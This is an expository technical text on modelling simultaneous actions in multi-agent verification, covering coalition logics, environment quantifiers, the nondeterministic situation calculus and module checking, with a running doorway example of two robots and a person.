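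Concurrent-action lists save a lot of writing, since actions that never affect each other need no entries, but the modeller has to notice which actions conflict. If one action makes a fact true and another makes it false, Boutilier and Brafman expect the modeller either to describe what really happens or to forbid the combination. A program could find and forbid such pairs automatically, but Boutilier and Brafman warn that this is valid only if agents can't meaningfully perform the two actions together. The lists can also conflict with each other. If action a needs b in the same step and b's list forbids a, then a can never have its intended effect.

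Boutilier and Brafman assume a central controller that chooses the joint action for all agents, so excluding a combination just means that the controller never picks it. When verifying a system without such a controller, excluding a combination means assuming that it can't occur. If that assumption is false, the model checker never examines the resulting accident and may report that an unsafe system is safe.

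### Actions that have to happen together

Some actions achieve nothing unless another happens at the same moment. Opening a door, for example, requires turning the knob while pushing. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, observes that agents who take turns, like drivers at traffic lights, can't interfere with each other, but turn-taking also rules out joint effects, such as lifting the table that needed two robots.

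A general ban on interference has the same drawback. When two agents push a box, each push changes the box's position, which is a precondition of the other push, so the no-moving-targets rule forbids the pair. Shekhar sees no reason to forbid these joint pushes. He also considers a boat that can make only one trip, so everyone who needs it must sail at the same time. If the model bans this, they can't reach their goal.

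In verification, the missing joint effect may be one the designer wants to prevent. Suppose two passers-by together could push a heavy cabinet in front of the door, but neither could alone. If the model forbids simultaneous pushes, a proof that the doorway stays clear holds only when people push one at a time.

Boutilier and Brafman can express such cases with plain entries in the concurrent-action list. Shekhar objects that the conditional effects can become very complicated, and that adding one more agent can cancel effects that a smaller group had. He instead defines "collaborative actions", such as 2push for two agents who push a heavy box together. A joint action then consists of single-agent and collaborative actions whose effects add up.

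This requires a rule about how to divide a joint action into parts. Suppose that pushing a box alone makes an agent tired but pushing it in pairs doesn't. If three agents push, we could describe this as a 2push by the first two and a separate push by the third, which would leave the third agent tired even though it had help. Shekhar rejects this description because the pushes of the second and third agents would also form a 2push. In general, individual actions from two or more parts must not together match a collaborative action that the modeller has defined. If three agents can push the box together, the modeller also has to define 3push, because otherwise the model has no joint action in which all three push it.

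Shekhar also adopts a simpler method from Crosby, Jonsson and Rovatsos, which sets a minimum or maximum number of agents using an object at once. For example, a boat might need at least two agents to sail it, and a bridge might hold at most three. These limits can express which combinations of actions are required or forbidden, but they don't change the effects of a permitted combination.

### Giving the clash a result

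The modeller can also allow every joint action and define what happens when actions conflict. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) uses an inertial rule, under which a fact keeps its previous truth value if simultaneous actions would give it different ones. The rule gives every joint action exactly one result without needing a list of exceptions.

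However, the rule is applied to each fact separately, which can produce impossible states. Suppose again that two agents sail the same boat from its home port, one to A and the other to B. If each action only deletes "at home" and adds its own destination, the actions don't conflict over any fact, and the boat arrives in both places. If each action also deletes the other's destination, the actions conflict over both destinations, which stay false. Both actions still delete "at home", so the boat is nowhere. A single variable for the boat's position would avoid this, and the boat would stay at home. Even then, the agents are unharmed by the conflict, so the rule can hide damage.

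Contradictory effects can't arise if each variable has only one agent that can change it. Interpreted systems work this way, since each agent's evolution function updates only that agent's local state. According to Shekhar, work on planning with simultaneous actions typically uses a similar restriction, considering only actions that affect different variables or have the same effect on a shared one.

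If a variable has an owner, the owner has to resolve conflicting actions on it. For example, if the boat is an agent that owns its position, its evolution function has to specify where it goes when two people steer it in different directions. Ownership doesn't prevent collisions, because two robots that each own their position can both move to the same place. An action may also depend on a variable that another agent owns, so its preconditions can stop holding while an agent performs it.

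*Autonomous Agents Coordination* (Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli, 2018) presents a system in which a supervisor resolves conflicts between agents' actions. The agents make their own plans and communicate through Linda, a model in which programs exchange data on a shared blackboard. In each step they submit the actions they want to take, and the supervisor looks for actions that would give the same variable different values. It first drops the actions of low-priority agents. If conflicts remain, it either picks a single action at random or computes a maximal set of compatible actions. Alternatively, it can leave the conflicting agents to negotiate. An agent whose action doesn't go ahead receives a failure message and may then try again later, make a new plan or give up.

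In one example, agents a, b and c want to set the same variable to 1, 2 and 3. Agent c has lower priority, so it loses and tries again three steps later. If the supervisor then chooses between a and b alphabetically, the variable becomes 1 and b's action fails. If a and b negotiate instead, a's instructions are to retry after two steps and b's are to give up, so neither acts and the variable keeps its value.

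Dovier and colleagues note that the supervisor can become a bottleneck, because all the conflicting agents have to wait for its decision. It also complicates verification. If the supervisor picks at random, the model has to assign that choice to some agent, and if it uses fixed priorities, a low-ranking agent could wait forever. The real system also has to contain the supervisor. Programs that write to a shared database can have one, but two companies' robots in the same corridor may not, and a model that gave them one would leave out their collisions.

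The last option is to define the clash as a separate outcome. Parker and colleagues do this in an example where two vehicles approach a junction and each can move or wait. If only one moves, it gets across. If both move before either has crossed, the fact "collision" becomes true and neither can move again. The inertial rule would not produce this result, because "vehicle 1 has crossed" and "vehicle 2 has crossed" don't contradict each other. The effect of one vehicle's move has to depend explicitly on what the other does. Parker and colleagues prove that their notation can't express some transition functions without conditions of this kind.

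If the model includes a fact for the collision, the designer can require G ¬collision, and a model checker can return a run that leads to a collision. But the modeller has to know what physically happens in each clash. If the model disables vehicles that in reality would only scrape each other and drive on, the checker will report liveness failures that can't occur. The method also covers only the clashes that the modeller thought of. For the rest, the model applies its default rule, which may just add up the separate effects.

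### The doorway: from eight joint actions to six

The doorway example starts with eight joint actions. We can forbid both robots from crossing at once by giving "cross" a concurrent-action list whose only entry is that no other robot crosses in the same step. This excludes two joint actions in which both robots cross, one where the person leaves the door alone and one where the person closes it. Six legal joint actions remain.

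The remaining joint actions lead to the same six next states as before, because the two excluded ones, in which the robots bumped, had the same results as staying put. Across all the reachable states, 28 joint actions now produce the 28 pairs of the transition relation.

The transition relation is unchanged, but the model has lost information. If both robots follow the policy "cross whenever the door is open", they choose a combination that is no longer legal, and the model doesn't determine which one gives way. The constraint also makes r2's options depend on r1's choice, which the concurrent game structures of Alur and colleagues don't allow. The earlier version included the bump but had no fact to record it, so the designer couldn't require that the robots never bump.

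Two of the six remaining joint actions still contain a clash, because a robot crosses while the person closes the door. This clash differs in kind from the one between the robots.

| Criterion | Both robots cross | A robot crosses while the person closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory effects | no | no |
| Deleted precondition | no | yes, crossing needs an open door |
| Incompatible preconditions | no | no |
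| Competition for a resource | yes, for the doorway | arguably, since the door needs the same space |
| Same result in either order | yes | no, a robot can't cross after the door has closed |

The consistency test doesn't detect the second clash. If we add up the separate effects, the robot arrives safely in the right room and the door closes behind it. The jam happens only when the two actions are taken together, so the modeller has to write it into the transition function or add it as a "when" clause.

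The planners' no-moving-targets rule would instead exclude the combination, leaving four joint actions and no way for a robot to get jammed. The designer can't forbid the person to close the door, so the modeller may apply this rule only if something in the building keeps the door from closing on a robot.

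## When one agent's options depend on what another does

Forbidding the robots to cross together left the doorway with six joint actions. Standard game models assume that any action available to one group of agents can be combined with any action available to the rest. The six-action model violates this assumption because r1 can cross and r2 can cross, but they can't cross together. Although the transition relation is the same as before, this restriction changes what the agents can ensure, and excluding further combinations can change whether the system counts as safe.

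### Three assumptions

Coalition Logic, which Pauly proposed in the early 2000s, covers a single step. ATL extends it to longer periods. Coalition Logic's special formula has the same meaning as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ in ATL, so we use the ATL notation here. In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju (2024) argue that the models behind this formula make three assumptions that are too strong.

For a group A in state s, let av_A(s) be the set of joint actions available to A, and let out_A(s, σ) be the set of states that can follow when A does σ. An action is available exactly when at least one state can follow it. AG is the group of all agents, and σ ∪ τ is the joint action in which one group does σ and the other does τ.

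| Assumption | In words | Condition, for all groups A and B and every state s |
|---|---|---|
| Seriality | every group always has an available action | av_A(s) ≠ ∅ |
| Independence of agents | available actions of two groups with no common member can always go together | if A ∩ B = ∅, σ ∈ av_A(s) and τ ∈ av_B(s), then σ ∪ τ ∈ av_{A∪B}(s) |
| Determinism | a joint action of all the agents has one result | if σ ∈ av_AG(s), then out_AG(s, σ) has exactly one member |

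The earlier doorway model, with eight joint actions and robots that bump, meets all three conditions. The model with six joint actions is still serial and deterministic, but its agents are no longer independent.

Seriality fails in games that end. When someone wins at rock-paper-scissors, nobody has a move left. The usual remedy is to give the players a single action, doing nothing, which leads back to the same state. The doorway model treats a jam this way. Li and Ju see no real problem with this remedy, though it slightly affects the formulas. In a state without actions, no group can ensure anything, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is false whatever φ is. With the idle action, every group can ensure whatever is already true, so a jammed r1 "can ensure" that it is jammed. Li and Ju suggest marking final states with a special proposition to distinguish the two cases in formulas.

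A more serious danger in verification is that the modeller may create a dead end by accident. If the interference constraints exclude every joint action in some state, that state has no successors. "φ holds in every next state" is then true there for any φ, even one that can never hold, and a search that checks only next states will not detect the error.

### A chair, a doorway and a vase

Li and Ju give three counterexamples to independence, two of which come from the computer scientist Marek Sergot.

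The simplest has two agents in a room with one chair. Either can sit down, but they can't both sit at the same time.

Sergot's doorway is like the one in our example, but without the door or the person. Agents a and b are in the left-hand room. Each can stay or pass through, but the doorway is too narrow for both to pass at once.

In Sergot's other example, a precious vase can be in one of three places: "in", "out" and "over". Agent a can move it between "in" and "out", and agent b can move it between "out" and "over". When the vase is at "out", a can move it to "in" or b can move it to "over", but not both in the same step. The actions conflict because each moves the vase away from where the other agent needs it, not because the agents compete for space.

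Li and Ju call such actions conditionally available, because whether an agent can perform them depends on what the others do at the same moment. Chen and Ju (2025), in *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics*, add the example of a ship lock with two doors that can't both be open. Adam controls the front door and Bob the back door. In their model, the modeller doesn't have to list the forbidden combination, because the possible results of a joint action are the states that every agent's own action allows. If both doors are closed and both men try to open theirs, Adam's action allows only the state with the front door open and the back door closed, and Bob's allows only the reverse. No state is allowed by both actions, so the joint action is unavailable.

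### What a group can ensure in the general models

To allow for such cases, Li and Ju define general concurrent game models, which drop all three assumptions. The modeller specifies only what follows from each joint action of *all* the agents, and this may be one state, several states or none. The rest follows from that:

- a joint action of all the agents is available if at least one state follows it;
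- an action of a group is available if it is part of at least one available joint action of all the agents;
- the possible results of a group's action are the results of all the joint actions that contain it.

In a standard model, each action available to agent A is compatible with every action available to the other agents, whereas in a general model it only has to be compatible with at least one of their actions.

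As before, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true if A has an available action such that φ holds in every possible result. But the possible results now come only from actions of the others that are compatible with A's.

Li and Ju illustrate this with Adam and Bob, who are trapped in a gas laboratory after an earthquake. A damaged container may leak toxic gas, and there is only one gas mask. Each man can put on the mask or do nothing. Whoever wears it survives, and the other may die. Each can therefore ensure his own survival, but together they can't ensure that both survive. They may both survive if neither takes the mask, but this isn't guaranteed. In a version with two masks, they can ensure that both survive, because each can put one on.

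The example violates a law of Coalition Logic. For groups A and B with no common member,

(⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ψ) → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ).

Under this law, if one team of engineers proves that its robot can ensure φ in the next step and another team proves that its robot can ensure ψ, they can combine the results without examining the robots together. In a general model they can't, and the two guarantees can even contradict each other. For example, when Sergot's vase is at "out", a can ensure that it is next at "in", and b can ensure that it is next at "over".

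The same thing happens in the doorway. With eight joint actions, r2 could always bump into r1, so r1 and the person together couldn't get r1 through. With six, they can do it in one step:

| Formula, both robots on the left and the door open | Eight joint actions | Six joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨r1, person⟩⟩X right₁ | false | true |
| ⟨⟨r2, person⟩⟩X right₂ | false | true |
| ⟨⟨r1⟩⟩X ¬left₁ | false | true |
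| ⟨⟨r2⟩⟩X ¬left₂ | false | true |
| ⟨⟨r1, r2⟩⟩X (¬left₁ ∧ ¬left₂) | false | false |

The robots are no more capable than before. If r1 crosses, the only compatible action for r2 is to stay, so the formula for r1 depends on r2 giving way. Likewise, the formula for r2 depends on r1 giving way. In a general model, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ means that A can ensure φ *provided that A gets to carry out its action*. A designer who reads it as an unconditional guarantee will be too confident.

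A modeller can keep or drop each of the three assumptions separately, which gives eight logics. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (Li and Ju, 2024) gives each logic a complete set of axioms, from which all its valid formulas follow. The axiom for independence is the law for combining guarantees, but the paper also points out that this law can hold in a model whose agents are not independent. Suppose each of two agents has two actions, all four combinations would lead to the same state, and the model excludes one combination. The agents can still ensure exactly what they could before, so the same formulas are true with or without the exclusion. An engineer therefore has to look at the combinations themselves to find out whether a model restricts them.

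### The reply that agents can always try

A defender of standard models can say that the examples misdescribe the actions. Two people can't both sit on one chair, but they can both *try* to. If every action is an attempt, all combinations are available, though some attempts fail, and each agent's options are again independent of what the others do.

Li and Ju object that this makes availability trivial, since every joint action would be available. They want a logic that can express sensible statements such as "They cannot sit at the same time". They add that attempts seem to conflict with determinism, because the outcome isn't settled when both agents try to sit. In a more detailed version of Sergot's doorway example, both agents try to pass, and either both fail or a gets through because it is slightly stronger than b. Li and Ju do accept, following Sergot, that independence holds when the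 model contains only attempts.

For verification, the case for attempts is stronger than this exchange suggests. A robot's program chooses a command to the motors, but whether the robot then gets through the doorway depends on the world. Two robots with no link between them can send the command "go forward" at the same instant, and a model of attempts includes this case. The model can still express the fact about the chair as a fact about results, namely that no reachable state has both agents seated, and a model checker can verify this. Some commands may still be unavailable, since a robot without a gripper has no command for gripping, but availability no longer depends on what the other agents are doing.

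The doorway model with eight joint actions already treats crossing as an attempt, and the bump is the result of two failed attempts. The modeller has to know what effect the failure has, as with any clash that a model allows.

The modeller can answer Li and Ju's point about determinism in two ways. One is to describe the attempts more finely, so that the model distinguishes the ways of pushing forward that get agent a through from those that don't. The joint action then has one result again. The other is to add another agent.

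### The reply that the environment decides

The extra agent, e, is the "nature" player that concurrent game structures already allow for. In Sergot's detailed doorway example, e chooses between "a gets through" and "nobody does", and the choice matters only when both a and b try. Each joint action of the three agents then has exactly one result. Similarly, in a game where two players throw dice and the higher number wins, e can choose how the dice fall.

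Adding e as an agent doesn't change what the original agents can ensure. If A could ensure φ when the result was open, A can still ensure φ when e picks the result, because "whatever the others do" now includes whatever e does. Li and Ju accept this translation, but they doubt that it always makes sense to speak of an agent. They cite an example from Sergot's *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in Stit* (2022), in which two agents can throw a vase out of a window and it may or may not break. If it breaks, it seems strange to think that nature did something to contribute, though it is natural enough to suppose that nature makes rain.

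This objection matters if the question is who is responsible. *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot, 2008) describes two agents at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. One lifts its end, the other doesn't, and the vase falls and breaks. The agent that lifted might be responsible, or the agent that didn't, or both together, or neither. An invisible agent would only add another candidate. But a proof that the vase stays whole doesn't assign blame. It has to cover every way things might turn out, whether or not we describe them as choices.

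The extra agent e must stay outside the group whose abilities we are checking, because ⟨⟨a, b, e⟩⟩X φ means only that φ might happen next if e happens to act in a and b's favour. Adding e also deals only with uncertain results, not with options that depend on each other. Li and Ju could not think of a natural way to simulate a lack of independence in Coalition Logic. A modeller can still describe the situation differently, by treating the agents' actions as attempts and letting e determine their results. Sergot's doorway example then meets all three assumptions.

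### What an exclusion can mean

Some modellers will still prefer to exclude a combination of actions, if only to make the model smaller. In the formal model, an exclusion is just a joint action with no next state. Engineers who rely on the proof need to know why the modeller excluded the combination, and there are three quite different reasons for doing so.

The combination may be physically impossible. This is the only reason that fits Li and Ju's notion of availability, since they count an action as available even if the agent doesn't know about it, doesn't want to do it or would break a rule by doing it. Physical impossibility can be checked by measuring. If the doorway is 80 centimetres wide and each robot is 60, they can't pass through side by side. They can still set off together, but they can't both get through in the same step.

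The exclusion may instead be a requirement that the system's designers must meet by programming the robots so that the two never choose to cross together. Until they do, the exclusion does not hold. Researchers on multi-agent systems speak of social laws, which Sergot describes as obligations and prohibitions that let independent agents share an environment if the agents respect them.

*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators that grant actions to agents or take them away. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank for Bob, and the tank shouldn't get warm. Once the second robot has learned to move right, the designer removes "left" from the first robot everywhere except in Bob's room. The robots then can't reach the warm balcony before they have been to Bob, whatever they do.

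This method removes actions from individual agents, so it can't forbid a combination of two actions while leaving both available. In the doorway, the designer could remove "cross" from r2 in every state where r1 is still on the left. Each robot's options then depend only on the current state, which restores independence, and it is clear which robot gives way. But r2 must be able to see r1, and if r1 never sets off, r2 waits forever. Galimullin and colleagues also require every agent to keep at least one action in each state, so a prohibition that would remove all of an agent's actions in a state has no effect there.

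A duty has the advantage that the designers can check whether they have met it. They put the forbidden combination back into the model, add the robots' actual policies and use the model checker to search for a state in which the robots choose that combination.

Finally, the exclusion may be an assumption about the environment, such as "nobody closes the door on a moving robot". We cannot confirm this assumption by measuring the building or make it true by programming the robots.

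The doors of the ship lock might never be open together because the water holds one of them shut, because the builders have promised to fit an interlock, or because the keepers have instructions to open one door at a time. Chen and Ju's model would be the same in all three cases, but a safety inspector would want to examine the gates, the interlock or the keepers, depending on the case. Modellers should therefore record the reason next to each exclusion.

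### The doorway: from six joint actions to four

Suppose the modeller also excludes crossing while the person closes the door, as the no-moving-targets rule would. Four joint actions then remain at the start: everyone does nothing, the person closes the door while both robots stay, r1 crosses alone, or r2 crosses alone.

| | Crossing while the door closes leads to a jam | The model excludes crossing while the door closes |
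|---|---|---|
| Legal joint actions at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Reachable states | 12 | 8 |
| G ¬jammed | false, with a one-step counterexample | true |
| ⟨⟨r1⟩⟩X right₁ at the start | false | true |
| ⟨⟨person⟩⟩X left₁ at the start | false | true |

The four states that disappear are the ones with a jammed robot. The model had no other way for a robot to get jammed, so G ¬jammed is now true by definition. The checker will report the property as proved, but the proof only restates the modeller's assumption. With six joint actions, the checker instead returns the one-step run that ends in a jam, which the designer needs to see.

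The last two rows contradict each other in the same way as the guarantees about the vase. With four joint actions, r1 can ensure that it is in the right room after one step, and the person can ensure that it isn't. Crossing is compatible only with the person leaving the door alone, and closing the door is compatible only with r1 staying. The model doesn't determine what happens when r1 tries to cross while the person tries to close the door, although somebody or something in the building has to determine it.

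Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on the reason for it. As a claim about the building as described, it is false, because the door does close on robots. It would become true if the designers fitted a latch that keeps the door open while a robot is crossing. With the latch, the robot's crossing would also prevail over any attempt to close the door. Without a latch, the exclusion is an assumption about people, and the result should be stated as "no robot is ever jammed as long as nobody closes the door on one".

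A simple precaution is to run the checker with and without each exclusion to see whether the result changes. G ¬jammed is false with all eight joint actions, and it is still false with the six that remain when both robots are forbidden to cross together. Forbidding the person to close the door on a crossing robot makes it true, so someone has to justify that exclusion before relying on the proof.

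## How the environment's actions are quantified

With a latch on the door, the robots could cross without getting jammed, provided they use it properly. To check such a plan, a model must cover every action the person might take and must not let the robots choose that action. It does this with the logical quantifiers "there is some" (∃) and "for all" (∀). The result depends on which quantifier applies to each agent and on the order of the quantifiers.

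### A relation over states alone

Let s be a state, a the joint action of the system agents, and e the action of the environment. Legal(s, a, e) means the model allows a and e together in s, and T(s, a, e, s′) means taking a and e in s can lead to s′. In the doorway example, a is the joint action of the two robots and e is the person's action.

A policy p picks a joint action p(s) for the system agents in each state. Once the designer has fixed p, only the environment still has a choice, and the transition relation of the whole system becomes

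R(s, s′) = ∃e [Legal(s, p(s), e) ∧ T(s, p(s), e, s′)].

State s′ can follow state s if some legal environment action leads from s to s′ while the system follows its policy. This existential quantification turns a relation over states and environment actions into one over states alone, which a model checker searches.

In the doorway example without a latch, the model forbids the robots to cross together but lets the door close on either of them. If r1 crosses whenever it is on the left and the door is open, and r2 always stays, then R contains two pairs from the initial state. r1 reaches the right room if the person leaves the door alone, and gets jammed if the person closes it. R excludes the other four next states in the bare transition relation because they would require the robots to act differently. Only 4 states are reachable under this policy, compared with 12 without it.

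R doesn't record which action the person took, but if the checker finds a counterexample, it can recover the person's actions by looking up a suitable e in T for each step. If a policy depends on the history, for example because r1 gives up after three attempts, the modeller adds the number of attempts to the state, and the same definition works.

### Why "some" in the relation gives "all" in the proof

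The designer wants the robots to be safe whatever the person does, so it may seem odd that R contains "some" and not "all". But R lists what *can* happen, and safety means that nothing bad is on the list. Let Bad(s′) mean that a robot is jammed in s′. No bad state can follow s if

¬∃s′ [R(s, s′) ∧ Bad(s′)].

Replacing R by its definition gives

¬∃s′ ∃e [Legal(s, p(s), e) ∧ T(s, p(s), e, s′) ∧ Bad(s′)],

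and moving the negation inwards turns each "some" into "all":

∀e ∀s′ [Legal(s, p(s), e) ∧ T(s, p(s), e, s′) → ¬Bad(s′)].

So if no single environment action leads to a bad state, every environment action is safe.

The argument extends to longer runs because a state is reachable in n steps of R exactly when some sequence of n legal environment actions leads there. If the search finds no bad state, no such sequence leads to one, even if the person is trying to trap a robot. Liveness works the same way. F right₁ holds if r1 arrives on every infinite run of R, and those runs cover every infinite sequence of legal environment actions.

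Writing "for all e" into R would make the check less cautious, even if the modeller meant it as a precaution. R would then contain only the next states that occur whatever the person does. When r1 crosses without a latch, no such state exists, because one of the person's actions lets r1 through and the other jams it. The start would therefore have no successors, and the checker would never find the jam.

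### Finding a policy

A designer who doesn't have a policy yet has to find an action for the system as well. The system needs *some* action that works against *all* actions of the environment. For a set X of states, the states from which the system can force the next state to be in X are

Force(X) is the set of states s in which the agents have a joint action a that guarantees the next state is in X, whichever legal action e the environment takes. Formally, Force(X) = { s : ∃a [ ∃e Legal(s, a, e) ∧ ∀e ∀s′ (Legal(s, a, e) ∧ T(s, a, e, s′) → s′ ∈ X) ] }, where Legal(s, a, e) means that a and e can be taken together in s, and T(s, a, e, s′) means that they can lead to s′. The condition ∃e Legal(s, a, e) excludes joint actions for which the environment has no legal action, since these would satisfy the universal condition vacuously.

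The part "∃e Legal(s, a, e)" requires the environment to have at least one legal action. For a single step, the full condition is the same as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X in alternating-time temporal logic, where A is the group of system agents.

At the start of the doorway example, the robots can force a state in which no robot is jammed, but they cannot force one in which r1 is in the right room.

Researchers on two-player games call Force(X) the controllable predecessor of X. *Solving Games without Controllable Predecessor*, by Narodytska, Legg and colleagues, describes the traditional way to solve such games, which is to compute the winning states iteratively. To find out whether the system can eventually reach X, a program starts with X and keeps adding the states from which the system can force the next state to be in the set, until there are none left to add. If the program also records the action that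 let it add each state, those actions form a policy.

### The nondeterministic situation calculus

The situation calculus, the first-order language behind the repair shop example, normally gives each action a single result. One way to model a coin flip is with two actions, flipHead and flipTail, but De Giacomo and Lespérance (2021) object in *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* that this doesn't separate the agent's decision to flip from the outcome, which the agent doesn't control. Another way is to add a separate event for how the coin lands, but they find the extra bookkeeping cumbersome.

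Every action has an extra argument for the environment's reaction. The agent performs A(x), where x stands for details such as which block to lift, and the environment then chooses a reaction e. The complete action is A(x, e), which has exactly one result. For example, when a robot tries to lift a block off a stack, the reaction determines whether it ends up holding the block, drops it on the table or leaves it where it was.

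Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, had already used an action argument of this kind. In their action advance(x, y), x is the distance a robot tries to move and y is the distance it actually moves, so a robot that aims for 0.7 metres may travel 0.8. They were interested in how likely each outcome is, whereas De Giacomo and Lespérance leave out probabilities and use the extra argument to quantify separately over the agent's choice and the environment's choice.

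They write Do_ag(A(x), s, s′) when the agent action A(x) may lead from situation s to situation s′. This is true if and only if

∃e [Poss(A(x, e), s) ∧ A(x, e) leads from s to s′].

Here Poss(A(x, e), s) means that the complete action is possible in situation s. The definition has the same form as R, with a single agent action in place of the one the policy picks. Two further definitions build on it:

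CertainlyAfter(A(x), φ, s) ≐ ∀s′ [Do_ag(A(x), s, s′) → φ holds in s′],

PossiblyAfter(A(x), φ, s) ≐ ∃s′ [Do_ag(A(x), s, s′) ∧ φ holds in s′].

*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), a formal model of the software that surrounds an AI agent, uses the terms "possible" and "necessary" goal satisfaction for the same pair of ideas. Goal satisfaction is possible if the goal holds in at least one next configuration.

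De Giacomo and Lespérance's running example is an agent on a track, which starts at position 0. The action fwd moves it forward by one or two positions, and the environment decides which. The action bk1 moves it back by exactly one and is possible only if its position is greater than 0. After one fwd, the agent is certainly at 1 or 2, possibly at 1, and possibly at 2. The definitions also apply to sequences of actions:

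| Agent actions, starting at 0 | Possible final positions | Can the agent always finish? |
|---|---|---|
| fwd | 1 or 2 | yes |
| fwd, fwd | 2, 3 or 4 | yes |
| fwd, bk1 | 0 or 1 | yes |
| fwd, bk1, bk1 | 0 | no |

In the last row, the agent is "certainly" at 0 after the three actions, because it ends up there whenever it completes them. But if fwd moved it by only one position, it is back at 0 after the first bk1 and can't perform the second. De Giacomo and Lespérance therefore define a stronger condition, ForcesAfter, which also requires that the agent can complete the sequence however the environment reacts. They compare the two conditions to partial and total correctness of programs. A partially correct program never gives a wrong result but may not give one at all, while a totally correct program also always finishes.

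Suppose the agent has to get to position 3. No fixed sequence of actions guarantees this, because the end position of any sequence containing fwd depends on whether each fwd moves one position or two. A policy can guarantee it by reacting to what has happened so far. It goes forward while the position is below 3, goes back if it is above 3, and stops at 3. This takes at most four actions. In the slowest case, the agent goes from 0 to 1, 2, 4 and back to 3.

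A fixed sequence of actions has to work for all the environment's reactions, so the quantifiers over the agent's actions all come before those over the reactions. With a policy, the quantifiers alternate, because the agent picks its second action after seeing the first reaction. De Giacomo and Lespérance express this alternation with the predicate AgtCanForce, which holds in every situation where the agent has reached the goal or has an action after which AgtCanForce holds again for every reaction. They take the smallest set of situations that satisfies this definition, so a strategy that never reaches the goal doesn't count.

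### When "for all" has nothing to range over

A theory of this kind has to meet two requirements for each agent action:

- reaction independence: ∀e [Poss(A(x, e), s) → Poss_ag(A(x), s)];
- reaction existence: Poss_ag(A(x), s) → ∃e Poss(A(x, e), s).

Poss_ag(A(x), s) is the agent's own precondition and doesn't contain e. Under the first requirement, a complete action is possible only if the agent's precondition holds. Under the second, if that precondition holds, the environment has at least one possible reaction. The environment therefore can't stop the agent from acting, but it may still make the action fail, as when a lifted block falls back onto the table.

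To see why reaction existence matters, suppose the track ends in a wall at position 5. The modeller removes both reactions to fwd there, since the wall blocks a move of one or two positions, but forgets to change the agent's precondition, which still allows fwd everywhere. No situation can then follow fwd at position 5, so CertainlyAfter(fwd, φ, s) is vacuously true there for every φ, including "the agent is at position 100". By the definition of AgtCanForce, an agent at the wall would count as able to force any goal.

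The modeller can fix this by making fwd unavailable at the wall, or by adding a reaction in which the agent bumps into the wall and stays at 5. The second fix treats fwd as an attempt to move forward. The definition of Force above avoids the problem by requiring at least one legal environment action, as the extra condition in the repair shop model does.

The two requirements don't guarantee that the listed reactions are realistic. The doorway model with four joint actions, which excluded closing the door on a crossing robot, satisfies both. The precondition for crossing is that r1 is on the left and the door is open, and the person can always react by leaving the door alone. It would then be provable that r1 can ensure it gets through. In a model where the agent acts and the environment reacts, the modeller can accidentally let the agent's action take away the environment's options.

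### A good run doesn't mean that the system can bring it about

If a model checker finds a run in which r1 reaches the right room, that run may depend on what the person does. It therefore does not show that r1 can get there however the person acts.

Planners distinguish two kinds of plan here. As Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023) define them in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, a weak plan reaches the goal if the environment cooperates, while a strong plan reaches it however the environment reacts. In their example, a car has to get from place 11 to place 13 and may get a flat tyre on any leg of the journey. The short route goes through place 12, where there is no spare tyre, so it is only a weak plan. A flat on the first leg leaves the car stranded. A longer route through places 21, 31 and 22 has a spare at every stop, and a flat on the last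 leg doesn't matter because the car has arrived. This gives a strong plan. (The rule printed in the paper sends the car only to unvisited places with a spare. It needs an exception for the last leg, since place 13 has none.)

The confusion can arise from the familiar situation calculus notation Do(δ, s, s′), which means that an agent program δ can run from s and finish in s′. If every action has one result, the agent can also follow s′ as a plan, because s′ records all the actions taken. This no longer works once the environment reacts. Lespérance's lecture slides *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (2024) point out that Do then means only that s′ is reachable if the agent and the environment cooperate. De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that the two readings agree when the environment has just one possible reaction to each action.

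### Module checking

In *Module Checking*, Kupferman and Vardi (1996) found the same problem in model checkers. They compare two drinks machines that repeatedly boil water and then serve coffee or tea. The first machine chooses the drink itself, so it is a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state. The second lets the customer choose, so it is an open system. The two machines have the same possible runs.

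In computation tree logic (CTL), where A means "on every run from here" and E means "on some run from here", the formula AG EF tea says that it is always possible for the machine to serve tea eventually. This is true of the first machine but false of the second, because the second never serves tea if every customer chooses coffee. The model checkers of the time treated both machines as closed and reported that the property held for both.

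To fix this, Kupferman and Vardi divide the states into system states and environment states, then unfold the model into a tree of all its possible runs. A particular environment may never take some of the branches at an environment state, so it corresponds to a tree with those branches pruned. At least one branch must remain at each environment state, because the environment can't be blocked altogether. All branches at system states remain. The system satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every tree obtained this way. One of the trees for the second drinks machine has no tea branches, so AG EF tea fails.

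For properties that must hold on every run, module checking and ordinary model checking give the same answer. Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* (1997) explains this using a maximal environment, which leaves every branch in place. Any other environment produces only some of those runs, so a property that holds on all runs with the maximal environment also holds with every other environment. The relation R describes the system together with its maximal environment, so R is enough to check safety properties and liveness properties such as F right₁.

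Removing runs can't break a property that has to hold on all of them, but it can break a property that needs a certain kind of run to exist. In another example from the 1997 paper, a machine offers ham or cheese sandwiches. It can always eventually serve ham with the maximal environment, but not with a queue of people who don't like ham.

Checking every pruned tree can be expensive. Model checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to its length, but for module checking the worst-case time grows exponentially with that length. The most common possibility properties, EF φ and AG EF φ, are much easier, and module checking them takes time proportional to the size of the model. Kupferman and Vardi do this for EF φ by marking states as "safe" (in their sense, that no environment can rule out φ from there). They mark

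- every state in which φ is already true;
- every system state with at least one marked successor;
- every environment state whose successors are all marked.

They repeat this until no new states can be marked, and the formula is true if the initial state is marked. This is the repeated computation of Force for a system and environment that take turns, with "some" applied to the system's choices and "all" to the environment's.

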